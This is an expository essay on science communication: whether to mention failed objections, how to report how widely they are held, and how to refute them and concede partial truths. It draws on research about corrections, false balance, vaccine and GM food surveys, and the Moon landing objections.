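Another fear is that a correction will backfire by making the false claim more familiar. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested this in *Reminders and repetition of misinformation* (2017), using fictional news reports in which a claim was later retracted. Retractions that repeated the original mistake worked better than those that avoided it, perhaps because readers could see exactly what was being retracted. So the risk of backfire is a poor reason to leave out an objection that readers already know, though mentioning it may still introduce it to people who have never heard it.

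### The cost of silence

Ignoring an objection is harmful when readers have already heard it. In experiments by Schmid and colleagues, a debate about vaccination did more damage when supporters of vaccination didn't reply to the attack. The experiments didn't test ignoring an objection that no one has heard yet.

Omitting the objection can also leave readers less able to resist it later. Cook and colleagues cite earlier research in which people resisted misinformation better after messages that named and refuted it than after messages that gave only accurate information. In pooled results from persuasion research, refuting an opposing argument also worked better than merely mentioning it.

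Leaving out the objection has another drawback, which follows from Begby's argument. Campaigners often tell their followers that the newspapers or the doctors won't talk about some danger. If a leaflet about the vaccine never mentions it, the followers have seen the prediction come true. A flat denial fits the campaigner's story almost as well, because a dishonest doctor would also deny the danger. An explanation that readers can check for themselves is harder to reconcile with that story.

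The second experiment by Cook and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the drawbacks of mentioning an objection compare with those of leaving it out. It tested 392 Americans using a petition in which 31,000 people with science degrees, nearly all without expertise in climate, rejected human-caused warming. Some participants first read a warning about fake experts, which used an old cigarette advertisement citing 20,679 physicians and never mentioned the petition. Everyone then estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, which is about 97%.

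| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the petition | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Saw the petition | 44.5% | 51.6% |

Among people who saw the petition, those given a warning were 7.1 points closer to the truth than those without one. Among people who never saw it, those given a warning were 4.1 points further away. These differences could be due to chance, although the warning did reliably reduce the petition's effect on strong supporters of free markets. If the differences were exact, warning everyone would improve the overall estimate only when more than about 37% of them were going to see the petition (4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 7.1) ≈ 0.37). The differences are too uncertain to make 37% a usable threshold, but the calculation shows why a writer should ask how many readers will meet an objection anyway.

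### A rule for deciding

The decision depends mainly on whether the reader asked about the objection, whether they are likely to come across it elsewhere, and whether they would act on it if they believed it.

Someone who asks about an objection has already heard it, so leaving it out of the answer can't keep it from them. People can also raise an objection by assuming it in a question. If a parent asks how far apart to space vaccines "to keep the autism risk down," a reply that gives only a schedule would seem to confirm the risk.

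If readers haven't asked about an objection, mentioning it may prepare them to hear it elsewhere or introduce an idea they would not otherwise have met. Which is more likely depends on their chance of hearing it anyway. Both outcomes matter more if readers would act on the objection. If it could lead someone to refuse treatment, for example, it is worth refuting for people who will hear it, but especially bad to introduce to people who won't.

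| Did the reader ask? | Likely to meet it? | Would act on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Answer it directly |
| No | Yes | Yes | Mention it briefly and say why it fails |
| No | Yes | No | Usually leave it out |
| No | No | Yes | Leave it out, but give the facts that would keep the reader safe |
| No | No | No | Leave it out |

A parent who asks when a child should have the measles vaccine will probably hear at some point that it causes autism, and might delay the appointment because of that. The answer should give the age and then explain in a sentence or two that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. Someone who asks how many people have walked on the Moon may well hear the claim that nobody has, but is unlikely to do anything because of it, so the answer can just be "twelve".

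Suppose a few people online claim that smoke alarms make their owners ill, and someone asks how often to test their alarm. Almost nobody who asks this will have heard the claim, but a person who believed it might take the alarm down. The writer should say how often to test the alarm and that a working alarm saves lives, without mentioning the claim.

The writer often has to guess at these facts, and a wrong guess matters more in some formats than in others. A person talking to a doctor or an AI system can ask about an objection the first answer left out, so it's reasonable to start with a short answer. Someone reading a printed leaflet can't ask, so the leaflet should cover the objections many of its readers will meet and might act on. If the claim about smoke alarms later reached the national news, the safety leaflet would need a sentence about it.

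## Stating how widely the objection is held

A writer who mentions a failed objection can report both how many people hold it and how well the evidence supports it. Readers often infer one from the other, and stock phrases such as "critics say" encourage this, but half a country may hold an objection that hardly any specialist accepts.

### What "critics say" implies

"Critics say that genetically modified food is unsafe to eat" is true if two critics say so. Most readers will take it to mean more than that, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained why. He argued that people in conversation assume that the speaker is trying to be helpful, and he listed maxims that a helpful speaker follows. Three of them matter here:

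- Give as much information as the conversation requires.
- Give no more than it requires.
- Be relevant.

Listeners use these maxims to work out what a speaker meant but didn't say, which Grice called a conversational implicature. By his definition, a speaker implicates something only if three conditions hold: listeners presume the speaker is being helpful, they have to suppose the speaker believes the unstated thing for the remark to be helpful, and the speaker expects them to be able to work this out.

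A reader of the sentence about critics can reason as follows:

1. The writer chose to mention these critics, so their opinion must bear on whether the food is safe.
2. It would hardly bear on that if they had no evidence.
3. If there were only a few of them, or if someone had already refuted them, a helpful writer would have said so.
4. So a fair number of credible people think the food is unsafe, and the question is open.

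The sentence doesn't state any of this. "Some experts disagree" has the same effect and also calls the objectors experts, even if they are two people out of ten thousand.

In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, Terzian (2025) applies Grice's account to news reports that quote opposing speakers. Suppose a network reports that A says climate change is real and B says it isn't. They can't both be right, so the report contains more than viewers need to learn the answer. Viewers who trust the network will assume it had some reason to include B. They may conclude that both speakers have something worthwhile to contribute, or that experts are divided.

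The network may have meant neither. Perhaps it quoted B to expose him as incompetent, and assumed viewers already knew the science was settled. Terzian uses the philosopher Jennifer Saul's term "audience-implicature" for a message that an audience reasonably but wrongly takes a speaker to intend. She accuses broadcasters of recklessness or negligence, not deliberate deception, because they could have foreseen what viewers would infer. That charge is fair against an organisation that has heard the complaint for years, but less fair against individual reporters, who, as Terzian notes, have less say over the format.

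She also defends the audience. If two art historians disagree about whether a painting is genuine, someone who knows nothing else about them should suspend judgment. A newspaper reader will sensibly do the same if the article leaves out that one historian used a method nearly all their colleagues reject. According to *Philosophical Challenges Facing Science Journalists*, scientists are better placed because their training helps them tell relevant from irrelevant disagreement, while outsiders routinely take any disagreement as a sign of ignorance.

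A question in a debate or headline can carry the same implication. In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate "Is climate change real?" with a man who denied it, and Read refused. Terzian points out that opening a debate with a yes-or-no question presupposes that the answer is unsettled. Asking which measures governments should put first would not have implied any doubt that climate change is real.

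Grice's account also suggests a remedy, because speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. For example, a writer can say, "Some experts disagree, but only three of them, and none has studied the subject." Stopping after "Some experts disagree" would mislead readers.

### Four rules for the sentence

1. Name the group. Write "about half of American adults" or "two retired physicists" instead of "critics".
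2. Give the denominator, meaning the total from which the objectors come. If 500 doctors sign a letter in a country with 250,000 doctors, the signatories are 0.2% of the profession. This doesn't show that the other 99.8% disagree, since most of them may never have seen the letter. A survey of a random sample is better, because it also counts people who don't object.
3. Separate the public from specialists. "Many people, including some scientists" merges two groups whose opinions deserve different weight.
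4. Put the verdict in the sentence that reports the objection, because some readers will see only that sentence.

Terzian describes a case in which the BBC followed the fourth rule online but not on television. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservative Party claimed to be building 40 new hospitals, but publicly available state documents contradicted this. The main television news presented the claim by the prime minister, Boris Johnson, alongside a rebuttal from the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn. Only visitors to the BBC's website learned which of them was right. Hughes and colleagues, who studied the coverage, called the television version "he-said-she-said" and the website's fact-checking page closer to "he-said-he's-wrong", which is the better model for a failed objection.

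### Genetically modified food

Applying these rules to real surveys takes some care, as the figures on genetically modified (GM) food show. Most come from the Pew Research Center, an American pollster. KVPR (2015) and Time reported its comparison of the American public with members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society. The more recent American figures appear in the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020).

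| Who answered | When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | October 2019 | How do GM foods compare with other foods for health? | 51% worse, 41% neutral, 7% better |
| American adults | Published in 2015 | Is GM food safe to eat? | 37% safe, 57% unsafe |
| AAAS members | Published in 2015 | Is GM food safe to eat? | 88% safe |

The 2019 figure is the most recent of these for the American public, but a writer shouldn't compare it directly with the 88%, because the questions differ. Someone can think that GM food is slightly worse for health than other food and still consider it safe to eat. The Genetic Literacy Project's headline loses this distinction by changing "worse" to "unhealthy". For a like-for-like comparison, the writer has to use the 2015 report, where the figures are 37% and 88%.

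The year of the survey matters too. WILL's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues* describes an earlier survey in which 39% of Americans thought GM food was worse for health. A 2016 Pew Research Center report mentions that observers suspect such opinions are "soft", so they may change over time and with the wording of the question.

Reports of how many people hold an objection can easily leave out those who don't know. *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds, but public still skeptical* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) describes an international survey in which a median of only 13% of people called GM food safe. Even in Australia, the most favourable country, the share was 31%. The rest didn't all think it was unsafe. In the Netherlands, 29% called it unsafe and 50% said they didn't know enough to judge, which leaves at most 21% who called it safe. A campaigner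 could truthfully say that most Dutch people with an opinion think GM food is unsafe (29 out of 50, or 58%), and a seed company could truthfully say that fewer than a third of Dutch people do. Both statements leave out the 50% who didn't know, so an honest report gives that figure alongside the 29%.

The 88% also needs to be labeled as the view of scientists in general, because AAAS members work in every field of science. Writing "88% of experts" would overstate it, since the poll was not specifically of people who study GM food. The verdict itself has to come from the research. WILL reports that there is essentially no scientific evidence that GM food is worse for health, and a National Academy of Sciences report confirmed this.

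Here is a misleading way to put all this together:

"Genetically modified food remains controversial. Many scientists say it is safe to eat, but not all do, and 51% of Americans think it is worse for their health. In an international survey, a median of only 13% of people called it safe."

Every statement in it is true. But "many scientists" could mean 30% or 88%, and the public's opinion appears where a reader would expect evidence against the scientists. The 13% comes without the people who said they didn't know. A more accurate version could read:

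A National Academy of Sciences review found no good evidence that genetically modified food is worse for health than other food, although 51% of American adults thought it was worse in 2019. In a survey published in 2015, 88% of members of the AAAS, a society covering all the sciences, said such food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public.

If there is room for only one sentence, the writer can leave out the survey of scientists and say, "About half of Americans think that genetically modified food is worse for their health, but research doesn't support this."

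The scientists' view is worth including when there is room, because readers often guess it wrongly. In the survey WILL describes, just over half of Americans believed that about half of scientists or fewer consider GM food safe.

### What consensus statements change

Several researchers have tested what happens when people learn how many scientists accept a claim. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach recruited 206 American adults online. They showed 163 of them a pie chart stating that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that 90% agree that all parents should be required to vaccinate their children, or both. The other 43 answered the same questions without seeing a chart.

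| Measure | No chart | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of medical scientists who agree that vaccines are safe | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Belief that there is scientific evidence that vaccines cause autism (1 to 7) | 3.07 | 2.15 |
| Concern about the risks of vaccines (1 to 7) | 3.51 | 2.93 |
| Support for vaccines (1 to 7) | 5.66 | 6.21 |

All four differences are in the direction the researchers hoped for, and the fall in belief about autism is large. But the comparison group had only 43 people, so the estimates are imprecise. Based on the published standard errors, the true fall in that belief could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. The paper reports the 0.58 difference in concern as clearly significant, but the same figures give it a standard error of about 0.38, which is compatible with no effect. The 89.8% is weak evidence of learning, since people who had just read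 "90%" may have repeated it.

Van der Linden and his colleagues think perceived agreement acts as a "gateway" belief, so learning about the consensus makes people less worried about vaccines and more supportive of them. Their statistical model fits this account, but they measured the beliefs in a single survey, so they can't rule out that people who already support vaccines give higher estimates of agreement.

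*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a much larger experiment, found smaller effects on beliefs. It covered 10,527 people, with national samples ranging from nine in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. At first, participants underestimated the share of climate scientists who agree that human-caused climate change is happening by an average of about 12 percentage points. Some then read the actual figure, 97%.

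The researchers measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message gave a more accurate estimate than about 68% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were only 0.06 to 0.10, or 52% to 54%. The effect on worry was 0.05 and may have been zero. The message didn't directly increase support for public action.

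These were convenience samples, and 68% of participants had a university degree, so the averages may not hold for whole populations. Still, the pattern matches two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They found an effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus and effects of about 0.1 on several attitudes. The vaccine experiment's effects of 0.31 to 0.55 on people's own views look high by comparison. People may defer more readily to scientists about vaccines than about other subjects, but the difference could also be due to chance in a small sample.

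So critics are right that consensus statements do little to change minds, and a campaigner who hopes one will win votes for a carbon tax should expect to be disappointed. But a writer who wants readers to know how specialists regard an objection has good reason to include one, because that is the belief it changes most. The 27-country experiment also found the message more effective among people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, though one might expect both groups to reject it.

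Another complaint, which is true, is that agreement isn't proof. A writer can respect this by reporting agreement as a fact about specialists and giving the evidence separately. A statement of agreement should also cover only questions the specialists have studied. The chart saying that parents should be required to vaccinate combined a finding about safety with a judgment about what governments may force people to do, which medical training doesn't settle. Leaving such judgments out may barely weaken the message. The vaccine researchers found negligible differences between their charts in people's estimates of agreement, and in the climate experiment, adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis made the message no more effective.

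### How much space to give each side

Accurate figures don't settle how much of an article the objection should take up. In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, the philosopher Gerken (2019) starts from two principles that journalists already accept. Balanced Reporting is the principle that they should present opposing hypotheses without favouring any, and Reliable Reporting is the principle that they should present only the most reliably based ones. A reporter can't follow both principles when one hypothesis has good evidence and its rival has none.

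Gerken thinks both principles are faulty, though many critics would drop only Balanced Reporting. Balance misleads readers about the evidence, but a ban on everything that isn't reliably based would exclude new hypotheses that nobody has tested and unlikely explanations that researchers still want to rule out, such as a possible side effect of a drug. Strictly applied, the ban would even forbid debunking, since a reporter can't refute a myth without reporting it.

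His solution relies on the fact that scientific support comes in degrees and that scientists can usually explain what it consists of. Reporters who present opposing hypotheses should do so "in a manner that reflects the nature and strength of their respective scientific justifications". He calls this Epistemically Balanced Reporting. Reporters don't have to mention every rival hypothesis, so an article on the movement of tectonic plates can ignore the flat Earth. But an article that does mention it has to make clear that the idea has no scientific support.

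This differs from reporting a consensus. Gerken would have a journalist say that a finding comes from a randomised trial and briefly explain why such trials are good evidence, instead of saying only that most scientists accept it. He worries that readers may see a consensus as a sign of partisan values, though the 27-country experiment gives some reason to worry less about that. He allows a consensus figure alongside the explanation, and he admits that reporters often lack the space or expertise for his approach and that nobody had directly tested it.

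*Partial to being impartial?* (2024) argues that complaints of false balance, such as those about the BBC's climate coverage, treat science as a special case and could put it beyond journalistic scrutiny. Gerken's principle also helps with this concern, because a reporter who has to describe how strong the evidence is must examine it critically, and will sometimes find that the scientists have claimed too much.

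Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should cover significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, not among the general public, and avoid giving "undue weight" to minority views. The flat Earth therefore has its own article but doesn't get equal treatment in the article on the Earth. David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, was more generous in 2022, saying in remarks Terzian quotes that everyone should expect the broadcaster to represent their views appropriately, "even if they believe the Earth is flat".

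Wikipedia's rule is useful because it keeps objections from getting space in a discussion of evidence just because they are popular, but it doesn't work as a formula for word counts. If 3% of specialists hold an objection, a strictly proportional 300-word answer would give it nine words, which is rarely enough to state it fairly, let alone refute it. Refuting an objection usually takes more words than stating it, so an answer can spend half its length on a failed objection without creating false balance, provided most of those words explain what is wrong with it.

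## Explaining why the objection fails

A writer can report an objection fairly, say how many people hold it and call it wrong, yet leave readers with no idea what is wrong with it. Here are two ways to handle a well-known objection to the Moon landings:

- "Some people think NASA faked the landings, because the American flag moves in the films and the Moon has no air to move it. NASA denies this."
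- "Some people think NASA faked the landings, because the American flag moves in the films and the Moon has no air to move it. But the astronauts were twisting its pole into the ground, which shook the flag. It then kept swinging because there was no air to slow it down."

The answer that ends with NASA's denial gives readers an argument for a hoax and no reason to reject it except the word of the agency accused of it. The longer answer shows that a real landing would have produced the same film. It is a refutational message, which mentions an opposing argument and says why it fails, while a nonrefutational message only mentions the argument.

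### What persuasion experiments found

In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments that compared both kinds of message with one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the results as correlations, where a positive number means the message was more persuasive than the one-sided version.

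| Message | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 42 | .08 |
| Nonrefutational | 65 | -.05 |

On average, mentioning an opposing argument without answering it was less persuasive than leaving it out, while answering it was more persuasive.

Both effects are small. If responses follow a bell curve, a correlation of .08 means that the average reader of the refutational message was more persuaded than about 56% of those who read the one-sided version, where no difference would give 50%. For nonrefutational messages the figure is about 46%. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compare such effects to IQ scores. If researchers scored persuasiveness on the same scale, a correlation of .10 would be worth three points, so refutation would gain a little over two. These figures compare two messages and don't show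 how persuasive either one is, so both could work very well.

O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face. Across all 107 studies of messages that mention the other side, the average correlation was -0.002. The average is near zero because the effects in the 42 refutational studies and the 65 nonrefutational ones cancel out, so it doesn't mean that mentioning objections makes no difference.

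The results also vary a lot from study to study. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range that should contain 95% of future results included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average will sometimes do worse. One of the two exceptions was giving more evidence, which had an average correlation of .225 and a range from .04 to .395. Those studies weren't specifically about refutation, but they are some reason to give the evidence behind a verdict.

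Journalists often don't even correct a false claim. During her 2011 US presidential campaign, Michele Bachmann wrongly claimed that the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine causes "mental retardation". In *False Balance in Public Health Reporting?*, Thomas, Tandoc and Hinnant (2017) analysed 200 articles about her comments. About 50% corrected the claim, and about 40% gave a counterpoint. Health reporters tended to do each more often than political reporters.

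A counterpoint adds someone with an opposing view. "A paediatrician disagreed with Bachmann" is a counterpoint, and it leaves readers with two people who disagree. A correction gives accurate information, such as "There is no evidence that the vaccine does this", but it doesn't explain where Bachmann went wrong. She was repeating one mother's story about her daughter. A refutation would add that a child can become ill after a vaccination without the vaccine having caused it.

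### The parts of a refutation

A full refutation has four parts. The example here adapts a correction from *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021), which tested it on the belief that alcohol promotes sleep.

1. The fact: drinking before bed makes people sleep worse.
2. The objection, stated fairly: people often fall asleep faster after a drink, so alcohol must help them sleep.
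3. The exact step that fails: falling asleep quickly isn't the same as sleeping well.
4. What explains the observation instead: alcohol can bring on sleep, but it then makes sleep shallow and wakes people repeatedly.

A writer who has checked the objection will usually know which step fails. If a premise is false, the writer should say which one. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the writer can describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as a drinker who falls asleep at once and wakes at three. When part of the objection is correct, as it is here, the writer should say so.

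Writers most often leave out the alternative explanation. Without it, readers know that they should reject the objection but still have an observation that seems to support it. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* tested corrections that referred to the false information directly or vaguely, with and without an alternative explanation. The table shows how much each version reduced later references to the false information, compared with no correction.

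| | With an alternative | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Named the false information | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Referred to it vaguely | 2.51 | -0.04 (no effect) |

A direct correction helped even without an alternative, but a vague correction helped only when it came with one. A sentence such as "Some claims about this have turned out to be inaccurate" is therefore a poor way to avoid repeating a false claim. Walter and Murphy's (2018) meta-analysis, *How to Unring the Bell*, similarly found that appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to a source's credibility.

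The evidence on how much to explain is less consistent. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky) found that more detailed explanations changed people's beliefs for longer. But *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) found that the style of a correction, including the depth of its explanation, made very little difference online. People scrolling through replies may not read closely enough for a good explanation to help. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many experiments in which strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones when people thought harder about the message.

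Explaining where a false claim came from is different from explaining why it is wrong. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told some people that misinformation had begun as either a deliberate deception or an honest mistake. They found no evidence that this worked better than just identifying the information as false. A writer with one sentence to spare should probably use it to explain which step of the objection fails rather than where the objection came from.

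### Answering the claim or exposing the technique

A writer can also refute an objection by pointing out a trick in how its supporters argue. In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) compared this approach with giving the facts in six experiments. According to Nieman Lab, 1,773 people took part online. They were first presented with an interview with someone who denied a scientific finding, and then with a rebuttal that gave the facts, exposed the trick, or did both.

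When nobody responded to the denier, people's attitudes to behaviours such as vaccination became less favourable. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and the researchers found no evidence that combining them worked better than using one. They also did not find that rebuttals backfired, even among groups they considered vulnerable, such as American conservatives.

*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives an example of each approach. Suppose someone says vaccines should be 100% safe. A reply about technique points out that this is an impossible expectation, because no medical product is 100% safe. A reply about facts describes how safe vaccines are.

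In teaching slides, Schmid (2023) lists five techniques: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, false logic and selectivity (choosing only the evidence that suits one's case). His example of attacking the person instead of the argument is that he is young and wants a great career, so people should doubt his claim that health communication works.

Naming the technique behind an objection refutes it only if the name identifies the step where the argument fails. The reply "No medicine is 100% safe" does this, because it points out that the objection assumes a standard nothing could meet. Calling an objection a conspiracy theory doesn't identify a failing step, because people do sometimes conspire. Writers have even used the label for the possibility of a laboratory accident in Wuhan, which remains open. The writer has to show how the technique makes the particular argument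 fail, which for a selective argument means describing the evidence it left out.

Exposing techniques has a practical advantage because people use the same few on many subjects. A reader who has learned to spot an impossible expectation in an argument about vaccines, rather than only learning how safe vaccines are, can recognise the same technique in an argument about water treatment.

### How much a correction can achieve

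People often keep relying on a false claim after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A correction can therefore only partly succeed, and a dispute about a large meta-analysis centered on how to count such results.

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin pooled research on corrections of false claims about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, "not successful". After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11 (Cohen's d) and not statistically significant.

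*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to pooling two different kinds of effect. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) explains the problem with a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. It would make no sense to average the five pounds lost (+5) with the five still to lose (−5) and conclude that the diet did nothing.

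To adapt another of his examples, suppose people rate their belief that eating ants cures COVID at 30 out of 100. Fake evidence raises this to 70, and a correction brings it back down to 50. The correction removed 20 of the 40 points that the fake evidence added, and 20 remained. The meta-analysis counted the points removed as positive and the points remaining as negative, so this experiment would average out to zero even though the correction undid half the damage.

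In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. They estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). With an effect of that size, the average person who saw a correction would hold a more accurate belief than about 65% of those who didn't.

They defend the pooling partly on practical grounds, since only 28% of the experiments measured both how far people corrected their beliefs and how much false belief remained. They also suspect that researchers who study corrections avoid publishing failed corrections, while those who study persistent beliefs avoid publishing cases where little false belief persisted. Combining the results made these gaps less visible.

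The possible bias is a good reason to think 0.39 is too high. It doesn't justify treating the pooled average as a measure of whether corrections work, because Chan and Albarracin define zero as "as much correction as misinformation persistence", which is a partial success. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, including those he calculated, because the studies differ so much.

A writer should therefore expect a good refutation to partly persuade many readers. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking*, found that false beliefs persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons for them. So a writer shouldn't ask readers to imagine why an objection might be right and then wait several paragraphs to refute it.

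### Whether the fact should come first

Some debunking guides recommend starting with the fact, so that readers interpret the false claim in light of it. Others start with the false claim, because people often remember the most recent information best, and because seeing the claim just before its correction may help them notice the conflict. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues compared the two orders in four experiments.

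| Who took part | What they read about | Which order worked better |
|---|---|---|
| 588 Americans | Climate change | Fact first on one measure, no difference on the others |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Climate change | No difference |
| 99 online workers, tested at once | Alcohol, hypnotism and other topics | No difference |
| 197 undergraduates, tested one or three weeks later | The same topics | False claim first, slightly |

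The exception in the first experiment was a question about the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. The correct figure, given in the text, was 97%. People who read the fact first estimated 88.7% on average, and those who read the false claim first estimated 76.7%. This gap is large, but it appeared on only one question.

In the final experiment, format explained about 2% of the variation in belief. When the researchers included beliefs about uncorrected claims, the figure rose to 28%. Giving a correction at all mattered far more than its order.

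Another popular recommendation is the "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of fact. In *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025), Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp report testing it on 1,046 people using false claims about cancer. It did no better than starting with the false claim, either immediately or two weeks later, though both formats were highly effective.

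Writers can therefore choose the order for other reasons. Putting the fact first makes sense if many people will read only the opening sentence. If a reader has just raised the objection, starting with it may sound more natural.

The four experiments also give a reason to state the facts as well as correct the myths. In the experiment with undergraduates, people who had read only corrected myths about a topic later rated true statements about it lower than people who had read nothing did. They may have assumed that whatever they heard about the topic was false. An article that refutes ten false claims about vaccines should also explain what vaccines do.

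### Five objections to the Moon landings

Suppose that a writer introduces the Moon-landing dispute with this list:

- There are no stars in the photographs.
- The shadows point in different directions, as if there were several lamps.
- The lander's engine left no crater.
- Radiation in the Van Allen belts would have killed the crew.
- The flag moves, although there is no air.

A reader who can't answer these points may treat each as weak evidence of a hoax, and five pieces of evidence that seem separate can add up to real doubt.

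Grouping the objections by their shared faults takes less space than explaining them one by one, and it shows readers what to look for next time.

People who raise the objections about stars and shadows expect a photograph to show the scene exactly as it was. The stars are missing because the astronauts were photographing sunlit ground and white spacesuits, typically with an exposure of about 1/250 of a second, and faint stars usually take several seconds to photograph. A five-second exposure would have let in 1,250 times as much light and made the ground completely white. Parallel shadows can appear to spread or converge in a photograph because of perspective, as railway tracks do, and uneven ground bends them further. If several lamps had lit the scene, each object would also have had several shadows.

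Some objections fail because they name a powerful cause without asking how strong it was in that case. A rocket engine can dig a hole, but the Apollo lander's engine was running at low thrust when it touched down, and its exhaust spread out quickly in the vacuum, so it blew away loose dust and left the firmer ground beneath. Radiation can kill, but the Apollo crews crossed the Van Allen belts quickly and received small doses.

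The flag objection doesn't belong in either group. It assumes that only wind can move a flag and overlooks the astronauts holding the pole. If writers force an objection into a group to make the list tidier, the group's shared explanation will miss the step where that objection fails.

Once readers understand the exposure time, they can see that photos from a real landing would show a starless sky, just as studio photos would, so the likelihood ratio for that observation is close to 1. If the same is true of all five observations on the list, the combined ratio is also close to 1.

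A short answer could read:

"People did land on the Moon. Many objections come from misunderstanding photographs. Exposures short enough for sunlit ground can't record faint stars, and perspective makes parallel shadows look crooked. Others are about radiation or engine thrust, but the amounts were small. The crews crossed the radiation belts quickly and received small doses, and the engine was running too gently to dig a crater. The flag moved because the astronauts were twisting its pole."

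### Twenty objections and room for three

A writer who finds twenty objections but refutes only three shouldn't list the other seventeen, because they would be nonrefutational mentions. The three also have to be a fair selection of the twenty.

1. Merge objections that differ only in wording. "The sky is black" and "there are no stars" need one answer.
2. Group the rest by the step that fails.
3. Answer the objection the reader asked about, if there is one.
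4. Use the remaining space for objections from the largest groups, choosing the most common or most persuasive example from each.
5. If one objection would be much more damaging than the others if it were correct, include it even if it belongs to no group.

Suppose the twenty objections fall into groups of nine, six and three, with two left over. Answering one objection from each group would cover 18 of them. If the three most popular objections all came from the group of nine, answering only those would leave 11 unexplained.

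Writers can also group objections by the attitudes behind them. *Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments* describes a survey that sorted 33 arguments under 11 "attitude roots", three to each root. Doctors rated how hard each argument would be to rebut while talking to a patient. Grouping by attitude is useful in conversation, where a doctor can respond to a patient's fear or distrust. For a written explanation, grouping by fault is usually better, because two people can make the same mistake for different reasons. Writers can also rate difficulty, as the doctors did, to check their selection. If the three chosen objections are simply the easiest to rebut, the writer may be presenting weak objections as representative of the opposing case.

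The fact that opens an answer helps counter objections there is no room to discuss. The Moon rocks, for example, are strong enough evidence of the Moon landings to outweigh many weak objections. A claim with less support would need a longer answer.

The writer should also say how complete the answer is. A writer who has answered three objections can say "Here are three of the most common objections," but should add "All the other objections fail for the same reasons" only after checking the others.

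## Conceding what is true in a failed objection

Some failed objections start from a true statement but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. People who say that vaccines contain tissue from aborted fetuses are wrong, but researchers did use fetal cells to develop some vaccines. If a writer just calls the claim a myth, a reader who looks up the history will learn about the cells and may then trust the objector more than the writer.

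### Splitting the objection

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion.
2. Mark which premises are true, and note the exact wording that makes them true.
3. Find the missing step, meaning the unstated premise that would get someone from the true part to the conclusion.
4. Grant the true part, and say in the same sentence why the conclusion doesn't follow.

As with any verdict, the answer should be in the same sentence as the concession, because "Yes, researchers used fetal cells" looks like an admission if someone quotes it alone.

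Holford et al. (2025) use the fetal-cell belief as an example of misinformation that draws on a partial truth. It splits like this:

- True part: researchers used cells from aborted fetuses to develop some vaccines.
- Missing step: whatever manufacturers use to make a vaccine ends up in it.
- Conclusion: vaccines contain tissue from aborted fetuses.

The claim that the rubella vaccine contains fetal tissue is false, but it draws on a fact that a writer can concede: "Viruses grow only in living cells, and manufacturers grow the rubella vaccine virus in laboratory cells descended from a fetus aborted in the 1960s. They then separate the virus from the cells, leaving at most traces of DNA, so the vaccine contains no fetal tissue." Claiming that nothing from the cells remains would also be false, because fragments of DNA can remain.

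Others conclude from the same history that taking the vaccine is wrong. Their argument relies on an unstated moral premise, that nobody should benefit from an abortion, however long ago it happened. Removing the cells from the vaccine doesn't answer this. A writer can point out that people who condemn abortion may still consider taking the vaccine acceptable. The Vatican, which condemns abortion, said in December 2020 that Catholics could take COVID-19 vaccines developed with such cells if they had no alternative. This shows that the Vatican considers the two positions compatible, but it doesn't refute someone who disagrees with the Vatican.

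### Facts, values and feelings

Psychologists have built this kind of concession into a method for doctors, the Empathetic Refutational Interview (ERI). The doctor asks about a patient's concerns about a vaccine, affirms whatever is reasonable in them, refutes the misconception in a way that suits the patient's motives, and then gives facts about the vaccine.

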